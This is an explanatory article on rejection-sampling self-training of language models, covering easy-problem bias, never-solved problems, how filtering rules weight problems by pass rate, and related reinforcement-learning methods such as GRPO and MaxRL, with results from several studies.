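# Easy-problem bias and never-solved problems in rejection-sampling self-training

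## How a model is trained on its own correct answers

Rejection-sampling self-training improves a language model on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model answers each problem several times, a program discards the answers that end in a wrong result, and the developers train the model further on the rest. Nobody has to write solutions by hand. In the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert traces the name to computational statistics, where someone who cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and keeps only the draws that pass a test. Versions of the method are also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, rejection tuning, RAFT and ReST-EM.

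Keeping only correct answers has two consequences. The first is easy-problem bias. The model produces many correct answers to problems it nearly always solves and few to harder ones, so the training data lean toward what it can already do. The second is that problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data. Many later refinements try to address one or the other.

### The loop

The developers start with a set of problems whose final answers they know, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. For programming exercises, they use a set of tests instead. The current model then makes N attempts at every problem. An attempt, also called a sample, a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer. Attempts at the same problem differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according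 to the probabilities it has computed. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the loop, calls the written reasoning before the final answer the rationale.

A program next compares each final answer with the known one and discards the attempt if the two differ. It does not check the rationale, so a lucky attempt, one that reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning, can survive. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a random guess on a multiple-choice question with five options is correct about one time in five.

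The surviving attempts become the training data. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a more specific set of texts, uses the same next-token prediction here as it would on solutions by human authors. For a problem x and a surviving attempt with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it minimises

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

summed over the tokens of the attempt. Each token thereby becomes more probable given the problem and everything before it. Discarded attempts do not enter the sum. The fine-tuned model then attempts the problems again, and a new round begins.

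In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 models make 32 attempts per round at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, for a total of 240,000 attempts per round. For 2,342 introductory programming exercises, they used 64 attempts each. The loop can also start from a weak model. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that correctly answered 36.6% of the questions in a commonsense benchmark after seeing a few worked examples. The basic loop raised its score to 68.8%.

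### One problem, worked through

Suppose a problem asks what 18 pencils cost if they come in packs of three at $4 a pack. The known answer is 24. In one attempt, the model reasons that 18 pencils make six packs and that six times 4 is 24, so the program keeps the attempt. In another, the model multiplies 18 by 4 and gets 72, so the program discards it. In a third, the model adds 18 and 6 for no good reason and also gets 24, so the program puts this attempt in the training data along with the first.

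The pass rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by the current model ends in the correct final answer. If p is 0.25 for the pencil problem, eight attempts yield two correct ones on average, but they may yield none. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is called pass@k. For a single problem, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.25, pass@8 is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 0.90. For a much harder problem with p = 0.01, pass@8 is only about 0.08, so that problem would produce no training example in about 92% of rounds.

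A pass rate depends on both the model and the problem. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather reporting, a 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit on 31.7% of its attempts and a 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%.

A never-solved problem is one with no correct attempt within a stated number of attempts. The number matters because a run of failures does not prove that the pass rate is zero. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, calculate that 128 failures in 128 attempts show only that the pass rate is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. In their tests, Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts at 25 of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. When they ran the same model again, with no training in between, it solved 7 of those 25 once each. After eleven such runs, or 1,408 attempts per problem, ten problems remained unsolved.

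### Choices that differ between versions

Published versions differ in how many correct attempts they keep for each problem. STaR has at most one to keep, because the model makes a single attempt, always taking the most probable next token. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten, so that easier problems would not dominate the data. The developers of Zephyrus-R1 kept at most two, preferring attempts with fewer execution errors. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, keeps only the first correct attempt out of eight. Under that rule, an easy problem provides no more examples than a hard one that the model has solved at least once. But problems without a correct attempt still provide none, and only 1,940 of the 6,000 prompts produced a training example. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples never beat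 its starting point on the development data.

Versions also differ in where each round of training begins. The newest model writes the attempts, but training need not continue from its weights. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the new data in every round, to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues did the same and compared it with continuing from the newest model. The two did about equally well on programming exercises of the kind used in training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RAFT, in which fine-tuning continues from the newest model. The recipe in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) does the same, with four attempts per training scenario in each round.

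Repeating the loop can work slightly better than collecting more solutions in a single round. Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% on MATH with three ordinary rounds, compared with 40.3% when they collected three times the usual number of solutions from the base model and trained on them once. On the programming exercises, however, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted a small set of problems.

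When no answer key exists, a trained reward model can rank the attempts instead, a variant Lambert describes at length. Picking the top-ranked attempt for each problem always yields a training example, even if the attempt is poor. A problem can be never-solved in the strict sense only if attempts are judged by a check they can fail.

### On-policy reinforcement learning and current practice

On-policy reinforcement learning also relies on attempts and an automatic check, but it replaces its data much more often. In self-training, one fixed model writes all the attempts for a round, and fine-tuning then uses them. In on-policy reinforcement learning, each update uses fresh attempts from the current model. Xiong and colleagues note that a strict version has to collect new attempts after every gradient step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,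 describes training steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others on the same question, so a wrong attempt among right ones becomes less likely, whereas self-training would only discard it. Constant resampling takes a lot of compute for large models, which Singh and colleagues give as a reason for separating sampling from training.

Developers often use both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline has a stage of rejection sampling and fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. Tencent did something similar with *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other agents in the physical world. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts per query. Filtering for correct answers and sound reasoning left about a million examples, which the team combined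 with other data to fine-tune the earlier pre-trained checkpoint in a single round. *GLM-5* (2026), a general-purpose model, was fine-tuned on data prepared with rejection sampling for logical reasoning, coding and agent tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools.

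For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model writes the attempts and a teacher model's token probabilities provide the training signal.

### What the filter leaves out

A training set might contain the pencil problem (p = 0.25), the hard problem (p = 0.01) and an easy problem that the model solves nine times in ten. If the developers sample 32 attempts at each problem and keep every correct one, the easy problem contributes about 29 examples on average, the pencil problem 8 and the hard problem 0.3. The easy problem then makes up more than three quarters of the data, even though each problem got the same number of attempts.

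Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems in the training set, which they attributed to the lack of a "direct training signal for problems it fails to solve". On grade-school word problems, the basic loop's training data still covered only 25.0% of the training set after 36 rounds. The model they used, GPT-J, was weak by later standards, but Singh and colleagues used a far larger model and still obtained at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. In 2026, Slinko and colleagues likewise complained that a large share of attempts on hard software tasks fail, and that the filter discards these attempts even when they are partly correct.

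STaR explains that a model gets no direct training signal from problems it fails to solve. But training on solved problems can raise the pass rate on related ones, so a problem that contributed nothing in one round may contribute in the next. Zelikman and colleagues observed this when they trained GPT-J to add whole numbers. The model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter, and then it improved. The model stops solving new problems when training on solved ones no longer helps with any that remain. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it, a method they called rationalization.

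### When a stronger model writes the data

The same sampling and filtering is also often used for distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's correct attempts. In *Marathoner* (2026), the large model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks under three different agent programs, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B trained on 40,820 successful attempts. *ActICL* (2026) instead uses self-training, with each model training on about 4,000 of its own correct attempts.

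*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "rejection tuning" both for training a model on its own answers and for training it on another model's. The paper measures easy-problem bias in MetaMathQA, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and then uses DeepSeekMath-7B-RL to write new training data for several other models. Some cases fall in between, such as Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, where a version already improved by reinforcement learning wrote the training data for an earlier checkpoint.

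It matters which model writes the attempts, because the number that pass the filter on each problem depends on that model's pass rate. A problem that the student never solves may be routine for the teacher, and the teacher's rationales may contain steps that the student would almost never produce. Singh and colleagues found that a small PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, probably, they thought, because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that a model distilled from a stronger teacher had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model, whereas reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts stayed within what the base model could already reach.

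Xu and colleagues ran the closest comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, drawing 256 problems per round from the same source, either on its own attempts or on those of gpt-oss-120b, a larger teacher model. Of 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, 8 to 11 showed a detectable improvement after training on the teacher's data, depending on the run. Only 0 to 2 did after each of three forms of self-training. One of these forms filtered attempts by the known answer, as was done for the teacher's data. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the count was five with the teacher's data and two with self-training, a difference too small to separate from chance. The training was short and covered one family of models, so Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to rarely solved problems and do not claim that self-training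 can never solve those the untrained model never solved.

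## How filtering weights problems by their pass rate

A problem's weight in training depends on its pass rate and on how many of its correct attempts the filter keeps. Easy problems can make up most of the filtered data and still change the model very little, because their examples mostly repeat what the model already does.

### What one correct attempt contributes

π(y) is the probability that the model, given a problem, produces the complete attempt y. This is the product of the token probabilities, so the fine-tuning loss for one attempt is −log π(y). The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that quantity fastest. Training on one attempt therefore moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y), which statisticians call the score function.

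The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct attempts. Calculus gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), and so

∇p = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y), summed over correct attempts y.

Now divide both sides by p. The left side becomes ∇p / p, which equals ∇ log p. On the right, π(y) / p is the probability of the attempt y given that the attempt is correct. The result is an identity on which everything below depends:

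∇ log p = the mean of ∇ log π(y) over correct attempts.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) both show that training on a correct attempt freshly sampled from the current model moves the parameters, on average, in the direction that raises log p, where p is the problem's pass rate. The filtering rule sets only how many such attempts each problem gets. If a rule keeps m correct attempts on average and chooses among them without regard to their content, the problem contributes m ∇ log p, or (m/p) ∇p, to the update. The weight function w(p), which multiplies ∇p, is then m/p.

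This formula does not hold for a rule that selects attempts by their content, such as Zephyrus-R1's preference for attempts with fewer execution errors, because such a rule changes the direction of training as well as its strength.

### The weight under each rule

If the developers keep every correct attempt out of N, a problem supplies Np examples on average, and its weight is w(p) = Np/p = N, the same for every problem. An easy problem supplies more examples, but each has a proportionally smaller effect on p. One training step on these data therefore raises the plain average of the pass rates. Davis and Recht note that this procedure is the simplest form of REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method.

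Suppose instead that the developers average over the correct attempts at each problem, so that every solved problem has the same total weight in the loss. A problem now counts once if it has at least one correct attempt and not at all otherwise. The chance of at least one is pass@N, which gives

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

Keeping a single correct attempt per problem has the same expected effect as averaging over the correct attempts, but it is noisier. With N = 1, the weight is 1 and the rule reduces to the previous one. As N grows, the weight approaches 1/p, which is the weight for log p. Even for a very hard problem, the weight cannot exceed N.

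Tajwar and colleagues rewrite the same expression to show what it optimizes. The fraction equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1), and the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Averaging over correct attempts therefore follows the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@N / N.

Here, more attempts change the objective as well as making the gradient estimate more precise, because each additional attempt adds a term that depends more on rare successes. With most methods, more attempts only make the estimate of a fixed gradient more precise.

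Capping the number of attempts kept per problem, as Singh and colleagues did at ten, falls between the two rules. In the earlier example of three problems with 32 attempts each, a cap of ten hardly affects the two harder problems but cuts the easy one's share of the data from 78% to about 55%.

The developers can also keep sampling until each problem has B correct attempts. Then m = B, and after dividing by B the weight is exactly 1/p. Davis and Recht show that this procedure gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p. It takes B/p attempts on average, so for B = 4 it takes between four and five attempts at p = 0.9 and about 4,000 at p = 0.001. At p = 0 the sampling never ends. Tajwar and colleagues relate this procedure to Monte Carlo expectation maximization, a statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is the reasoning that led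 to the correct answer, as it is in TRICE, an earlier training method.

GRPO gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change the expected gradient, because the score function averages to zero over all attempts, right and wrong together. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it. For a right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

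w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p)).

Davis and Recht show that weighting problems by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, corresponds to maximizing 2 arcsin √p. This formula assumes a very large group of samples for each problem. In a group of 16 with one success, that success gets a normalized reward of √15, or about 3.9, and the weight for very hard problems levels off at that value. The formula would give 31.6 at p = 0.001.

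### Five problems with 16 attempts each

Consider a training set of five problems, with 16 attempts at each and every correct attempt kept.

| Pass rate | Expected examples | Share of the data | Chance of at least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 62% | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 34% | about 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.4% | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.07% | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The rule makes a large difference for the problem with p = 0.05. If the developers average over correct attempts, this problem counts in 56% of rounds and its weight is 0.56/0.05, or about 11, compared with 1.1 for the easiest problem. For p = 0.001 the weight is nearly 16, but the problem produces an example only about once in 63 rounds if its pass rate does not change.

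### Why the share of the data is not the share of the gradient

The weight w(p) multiplies ∇p, which itself depends on how close the pass rate p is to 0 or 1. Suppose, as a simplification, that each problem had its own parameter z, called a logit, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that no two problems shared any parameters. A small change in z would then change p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying w(p) by p(1 − p) gives the effective weight, which determines how far one step moves z.

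| Pass rate | Keep every correct attempt: p(1 − p) | Average over the correct ones, N = 16 | Exact log p: 1 − p | GRPO, large group: √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because a different learning rate would rescale the whole column. (The first column omits the common factor N.) When the developers keep everything, the easiest problem supplies 62% of the examples but only 23% of the total push. The problem with p = 0.5 supplies 64% of the push. The very hard problem contributes almost nothing to either total.

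The mastered problem has so little effect because its examples largely cancel each other out. The score function averages to zero over all attempts. At p = 0.9, nearly all attempts are correct, so the average over correct attempts must be close to zero too. It is one ninth as long as the average over wrong attempts and points the opposite way. A single correct attempt can still have a large gradient, but most of that gradient raises the probability of one wording relative to other correct wordings, and the next attempt does the same for a different wording.

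Real problems share parameters, so the table is only a guide. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) uses p(1 − p) as a rough stand-in for a problem's sensitivity to training, though there it represents the squared length of the gradient. Tajwar and colleagues measured gradient lengths directly in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The classifier "attempted" an image by drawing a label at random from its predicted probabilities. After 1,500 training steps, they drew 131,072 labels for each of 1,000 images. With log p, computed exactly or approximated by averaging over correct attempts, gradients were long for images with pass rates near 0 and short for those near 1. With GRPO, they were longest near 0.5 and very short for hard images. Both patterns match the table. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model using the averaging rule on mathematics problems also had its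 longest gradients at pass rates near 0.

### Training repeatedly on the same attempts

The analysis above describes a single training step, taken while the attempts still come from the current model. Self-training usually takes many steps per round, often over several epochs (full passes through the data), so after the first step the model is training on attempts sampled from an earlier version of itself.

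When samples are drawn once at the start of a round, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as a sum of log π(y) over correct attempts, each weighted by the probability that the sampling model gave it. The paper lists STaR and ReST-EM among the methods that follow this pattern. Each problem's weight depends on its pass rate at the start of the round and stays fixed as the model trains. A problem that started at p = 0.5 and contributed eight correct attempts keeps all eight as training examples even after the model has mastered it.

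Why such training still tends to help follows from an inequality. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Setting u to the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one gives

p_new ≥ p_old + Σ π_old(y) log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)), summed over correct attempts y.

Fine-tuning on all the correct attempts raises the right-hand side, and therefore raises a lower bound on the new pass rate. The two sides are equal at the start of the round but can differ as the model changes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) credits this interpretation of fine-tuning to Qin and Springenberg, who tighten the bound by reweighting the examples.

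Training on fixed data also prolongs the influence of easy problems. With fresh attempts, a problem's influence on the model fades as p approaches 1, but with stored attempts it fades only once the model reproduces the stored texts in the proportions in which they occur. If an easy problem has 14 stored attempts, further epochs make those 14 texts more probable and other correct solutions less probable. Fresh sampling would average out these accidental preferences, but they accumulate when the same texts are reused. A problem's share of the data therefore matters more the longer a round lasts. This would also fit the overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspected in their second round on programming exercises.

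Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what model a round would produce if it fitted unlimited filtered data perfectly. The new model would behave as the old one did in its successful attempts. Russo proves that, to a first approximation, this is the best change within a limit on how far the model may move. The limit is strict about actions that the old model rarely took. At any point in an attempt, the size of the change depends on how much the chance of success varies with the next token. Where every likely token leads to success about equally often, the model hardly changes.

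A language model that perfectly fit the success-conditioned distribution would solve every training problem with a pass rate p above zero every time, whether p had been 0.9 or 0.001. Real rounds fall far short of this because they have few examples for hard problems and because problems share parameters. Problems with p = 0 gain no examples even in theory. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeated rounds converge to a policy that is optimal among the actions the initial policy could take. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so this restriction rarely excludes a solution, and the limit in practice is whether a solution is sampled.

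### What zero correct attempts prove

The earlier figure of 2.3% for 128 failures is the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate p. It comes from setting (1 − p)^N, the probability that all N attempts fail, to 0.05 and solving for p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N). With any higher pass rate, N failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the pass rate |
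|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.023 |
| 1,408 | 0.002 |

For large N, the bound is close to 3/N. A model that has failed a problem eight times could still have a 30% pass rate on it. Even the ten AIME problems that Qwen3-8B failed 1,408 times could each have a pass rate of 0.2%.

Each bound applies to one problem chosen in advance. In a training set with many problems, the model will fail every attempt at some of them by bad luck. Out of 1,000 problems with p = 0.05, about 440 would have no correct attempt among 16 and would look the same as impossible ones. The number of never-solved problems the model could solve with more attempts depends on how common low but nonzero pass rates are in the set, which we can't tell from the failures alone.

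*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. Training has only an estimate of the pass rate p, and eight attempts allow only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. Zheng suggests estimating the pass rate as (K + 1)/(N + 2), where K is the number of correct attempts and N is the total number of attempts. Sixteen failures then give an estimate of 0.056 instead of zero. None of this applies to STaR, which does not sample at random. Repeating an attempt gives the same text, so one failure reveals little about the pass rate under random sampling.

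If p really is zero, no weighting helps. Davis and Recht state that none of the methods they study can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### Whether one weighting is best

Davis and Recht show that rejection sampling, REINFORCE and GRPO each maximize some increasing function of the pass rate. They write, "We do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity," where h is the function and the identity is the pass rate itself. With a single problem, maximizing any increasing function gives the same result. The same is true with many problems if the model is flexible enough to solve them all. They compare the choice of function to the choice of loss function for classifiers, where the best option varies by task.

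Tajwar and colleagues argue for maximizing log p, where p is the total probability that a model answers correctly after sampling its reasoning. Developers would maximize log p in ordinary supervised learning, and they turn to reinforcement learning only because they cannot differentiate through the sampled reasoning. Since log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over all k from 1, maximizing p itself, the plain pass rate, keeps only the first term of the series. MaxRL, the method Tajwar and colleagues propose, applies the averaging rule in on-policy training and so keeps the first N terms (N − 1 in the practical version, which also subtracts a baseline).

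On ImageNet, where log p can be computed exactly, an untrained classifier began with a pass rate of about 0.1%. REINFORCE made no progress. MaxRL came close to exact training on log p once it had 1,024 or more attempts per image, and it did better than GRPO. Language models trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

The ImageNet result weakens Davis and Recht's case in practice but doesn't contradict their mathematics. All these objectives share a maximum, but a training run starting at 0.1% may never get near it. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice of function can affect how training proceeds. Tajwar and colleagues caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the classifier started from scratch, since REINFORCE did produce usable gradients on a pre-trained model.

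The two papers also disagree about whether log p is a likelihood. Davis and Recht say that it is one only if a problem has a single correct response, and that most problems have many. Tajwar and colleagues count final answers instead of complete responses and treat answers with the same meaning as one. This seems reasonable for a mathematics problem with a unique numerical answer, but less so for programming exercises, where quite different programs pass the tests.

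Another objection, raised in *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is that statistical theory favors maximum likelihood when the data come from a fixed population, but in reinforcement learning the data change with the model. This looks too strong for problems with one known answer, because the problems and answers stay fixed and only the attempts used to estimate the gradient come from the model. The paper argues more convincingly that the best weight depends on what the developers value, such as average accuracy or coverage of hard problems. Its method weights a problem by where its pass rate ranks among the others and how many problems have similar pass rates. This method consistently outperformed GRPO in the paper's experiments.

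The choice of function matters most when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift of probability among strategies that many problems share. Once strategies specialize, working well on some problems and poorly on others, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would avoid this trade-off, and Davis and Recht call the choice of function superfluous in that case.

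### Stronger weights and graded rewards

Zheng places the objectives on one scale with the weight p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives the plain pass rate, γ = 1 gives log p, and larger values favor hard problems even more. For each γ, Zheng derives the factor by which to multiply the average gradient of the correct attempts when K out of N succeed. At γ = 0 the factor is K/N, so a problem with one success in 16 gets a sixteenth of a full update. At γ = 1 the factor is always 1. At γ = 2 it is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is 8.5 for the same problem.

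An update 8.5 times the usual size, based on one sampled attempt, is very noisy, and if the attempt reached the right answer by luck, the model learns unsound reasoning from that enlarged update. Zheng splits the noise into a part from the random number of successes and a part from differences among the successful attempts. Both grow with the square of the factor. A larger γ can also appear to help just because it makes the updates bigger, so Zheng compares values of γ at equal update length. The best value then depends on the evaluation metric, the sensitivity of each problem and the noise, and γ = 1 is not optimal in general. Zheng supports this with proofs and stylized curves, which do not show how large the differences are in actual training.

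All of these weights assume that an attempt is either right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends log p to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The method takes the log of the probability that an attempt's reward exceeds a threshold, and averages this over all thresholds in that range. When rewards are only 0 or 1, exceeding any threshold means that the attempt is right, so the method reduces to MaxRL.

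To estimate the gradient, the method divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them exceed every threshold below 0.5, so each receives a third of the 0.5 credit from that range, or about 0.17. Only the best attempt exceeds the thresholds above 0.5, so it receives another 0.5, for a total of about 0.67. Its weight is four times that of each attempt that earned 0.5, whereas under ordinary expected reward it would be twice as large.

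Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on rewriting slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect rewrite and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. At the start, only 2.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts were both correct and faster. GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, soon trained the model to copy its input, with mean rewards just below 1. The new method reached a mean reward of 2.92, although fewer of its programs were correct. On held-out programs, the new method's best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

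In a maze task, the researchers varied how often the starting model found a shortest path. GRPO, RLOO and the new method performed about equally well when it did so fairly often. When success was rare, down to 0.01% of attempts, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, but the new method still improved, helped by partial credit for paths that ended near the goal.

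## How large the bias is and whether it does harm

The share of easy problems in filtered data is simple to measure. A large share does not necessarily do harm, because examples from problems the model has already mastered change it very little.

### Easy and hard problems in the filtered data

The best-known count comes from Tong and colleagues, who examined the part of MetaMathQA that contains GPT-3.5's new solutions to the MATH training problems. Human annotators had sorted these problems into five levels of difficulty, and level 5, the hardest, is the largest group in the original training set. GPT-3.5 produced no correct response to 51.1% of the level 5 problems, and that level became the smallest group in the new data, with 10.5% of the examples. The bias was milder on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because models easily find a correct answer to most of them.

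The imbalance can be much steeper. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on mathematics problems with a fairly even mix of difficulty. With 16 attempts per problem, the easiest of five levels supplied 51.1% of Qwen2-VL-7B's correct attempts and the hardest supplied 1.5%. (The first figure happens to match the one from MetaMathQA but measures something else.)

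Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared self-generated solutions to MATH problems with the original ones. The self-generated set had a smaller proportion of hard problems and shorter solutions, most often around 200 tokens. It also had lower perplexity under Llama3-8B, meaning the text was more probable under that model. Only the difference in difficulty is direct evidence of easy-problem bias. Easy problems tend to have short solutions, and text sampled from a language model tends to have low perplexity whichever problems it answers.

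### How the mix changes over rounds

Training on unbalanced data could make the next round's data even more unbalanced. Over five rounds with four attempts per problem, Guo and colleagues found that a growing share of the examples came from problems the model solved all four times, and a shrinking share from problems it solved only once. They call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. But some of this shift would occur even if training worked perfectly, because a model that improves will solve some problems four times that it previously solved only once.

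*DAST* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by grouping problems according to the initial model's pass rate and keeping the groups fixed. A problem counted as easy if Llama-3.1-8B solved it at least 80% of the time, and as unsolved if every attempt failed. The data still became more unbalanced over three rounds of ordinary rejection sampling. Responses were about the same length at every level of difficulty and shorter than the original dataset's solutions.

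Guo and colleagues found a larger change in length. In the first round, harder problems had longer responses. By the fifth, responses to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5%, to 136 tokens, and were the shortest. Some responses in the data had fewer than ten tokens and gave only an answer, although the prompt asked for reasoning. On hard problems, few attempts pass the filter, and a larger share of those that do are lucky guesses. In a variant where the model also corrected its failed attempts, removing the examples without reasoning raised the average score from 42.9 to 44.2. Part of the damage may therefore come from the poor quality of the examples for hard problems, as well as their small number.

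### Never-solved problems with newer models

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, sampled Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 5,584 MATH training problems from levels 3 to 5. The model failed every attempt at 823 problems (15%) and solved 1,758 (31%) at most three times. This is a clear advance on 2023, when Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2 failed all 32 attempts at about a third of the problems in the full MATH training set.

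Developers have moved on to harder problems, though. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of difficult mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning. The model solved fewer than half of them even once. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on software engineering tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection. After the tasks that the model always solved and some defective ones were removed, 1,413 remained, and the model failed all eight attempts at 54% of these.

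These shares are not directly comparable because the number of attempts differs, but they suggest that never-solved problems have not become rare in training sets as models have improved. The share depends on how hard the chosen problems are for the model.

### Whether the imbalance causes the plateau

Ding and colleagues studied the plateau on GSM8K with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions, and later rounds trained on the models' correct attempts. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than after the first round. With more attempts, they improved, but only until about the third round.

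Ding and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but whenever a problem had no correct attempt, they added its reference rationale, the worked solution that comes with the dataset. The models did better with these additions, whatever the number of attempts. The researchers attribute the improvement to rebalancing.

The experiment cannot establish this, because a reference rationale affects balance but also adds correct reasoning that the model had failed to produce. The additions also enlarge the dataset and mix outside solutions into data that would otherwise consist of the model's own text. They do little for balance among the solved problems. With eight attempts, an easy problem can still contribute eight examples, while a never-solved one contributes a single rationale. The result supports the narrower claim that correct solutions to never-solved problems are useful training data. A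 control run with the same number of reference rationales added to easy problems would have helped to separate the effect of balance from that of the added information.

Another experiment by Ding and colleagues used no outside text in the later rounds. They trained the same four models on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. When a model solved a problem less than half the time, they sampled up to 64 or 128 more attempts. Compared with plain self-training, average scores on the three datasets' test problems rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On three other benchmarks, the average rose in four comparisons and fell in four. Some scores moved erratically. Raising the limit from 64 to 128 lowered Llama3-8B's score on MATH from 14.4% to 9.7%, and DeepSeekMath-7B's from 33.1% to 25.8%. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence. Extra sampling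 also brings in new examples, so even a reliable gain could not be attributed to balance alone.

Guo and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because two of their methods use only correct attempts the model has already made. Capping keeps at most four examples per problem. Padding repeats examples until every solved problem has the same number, which gives each solved problem equal weight, as the averaging rule does. With Qwen2-VL-7B and 16 attempts, padding cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks after five rounds.

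| Model and attempts per problem | All correct attempts | Capping | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 42.3 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
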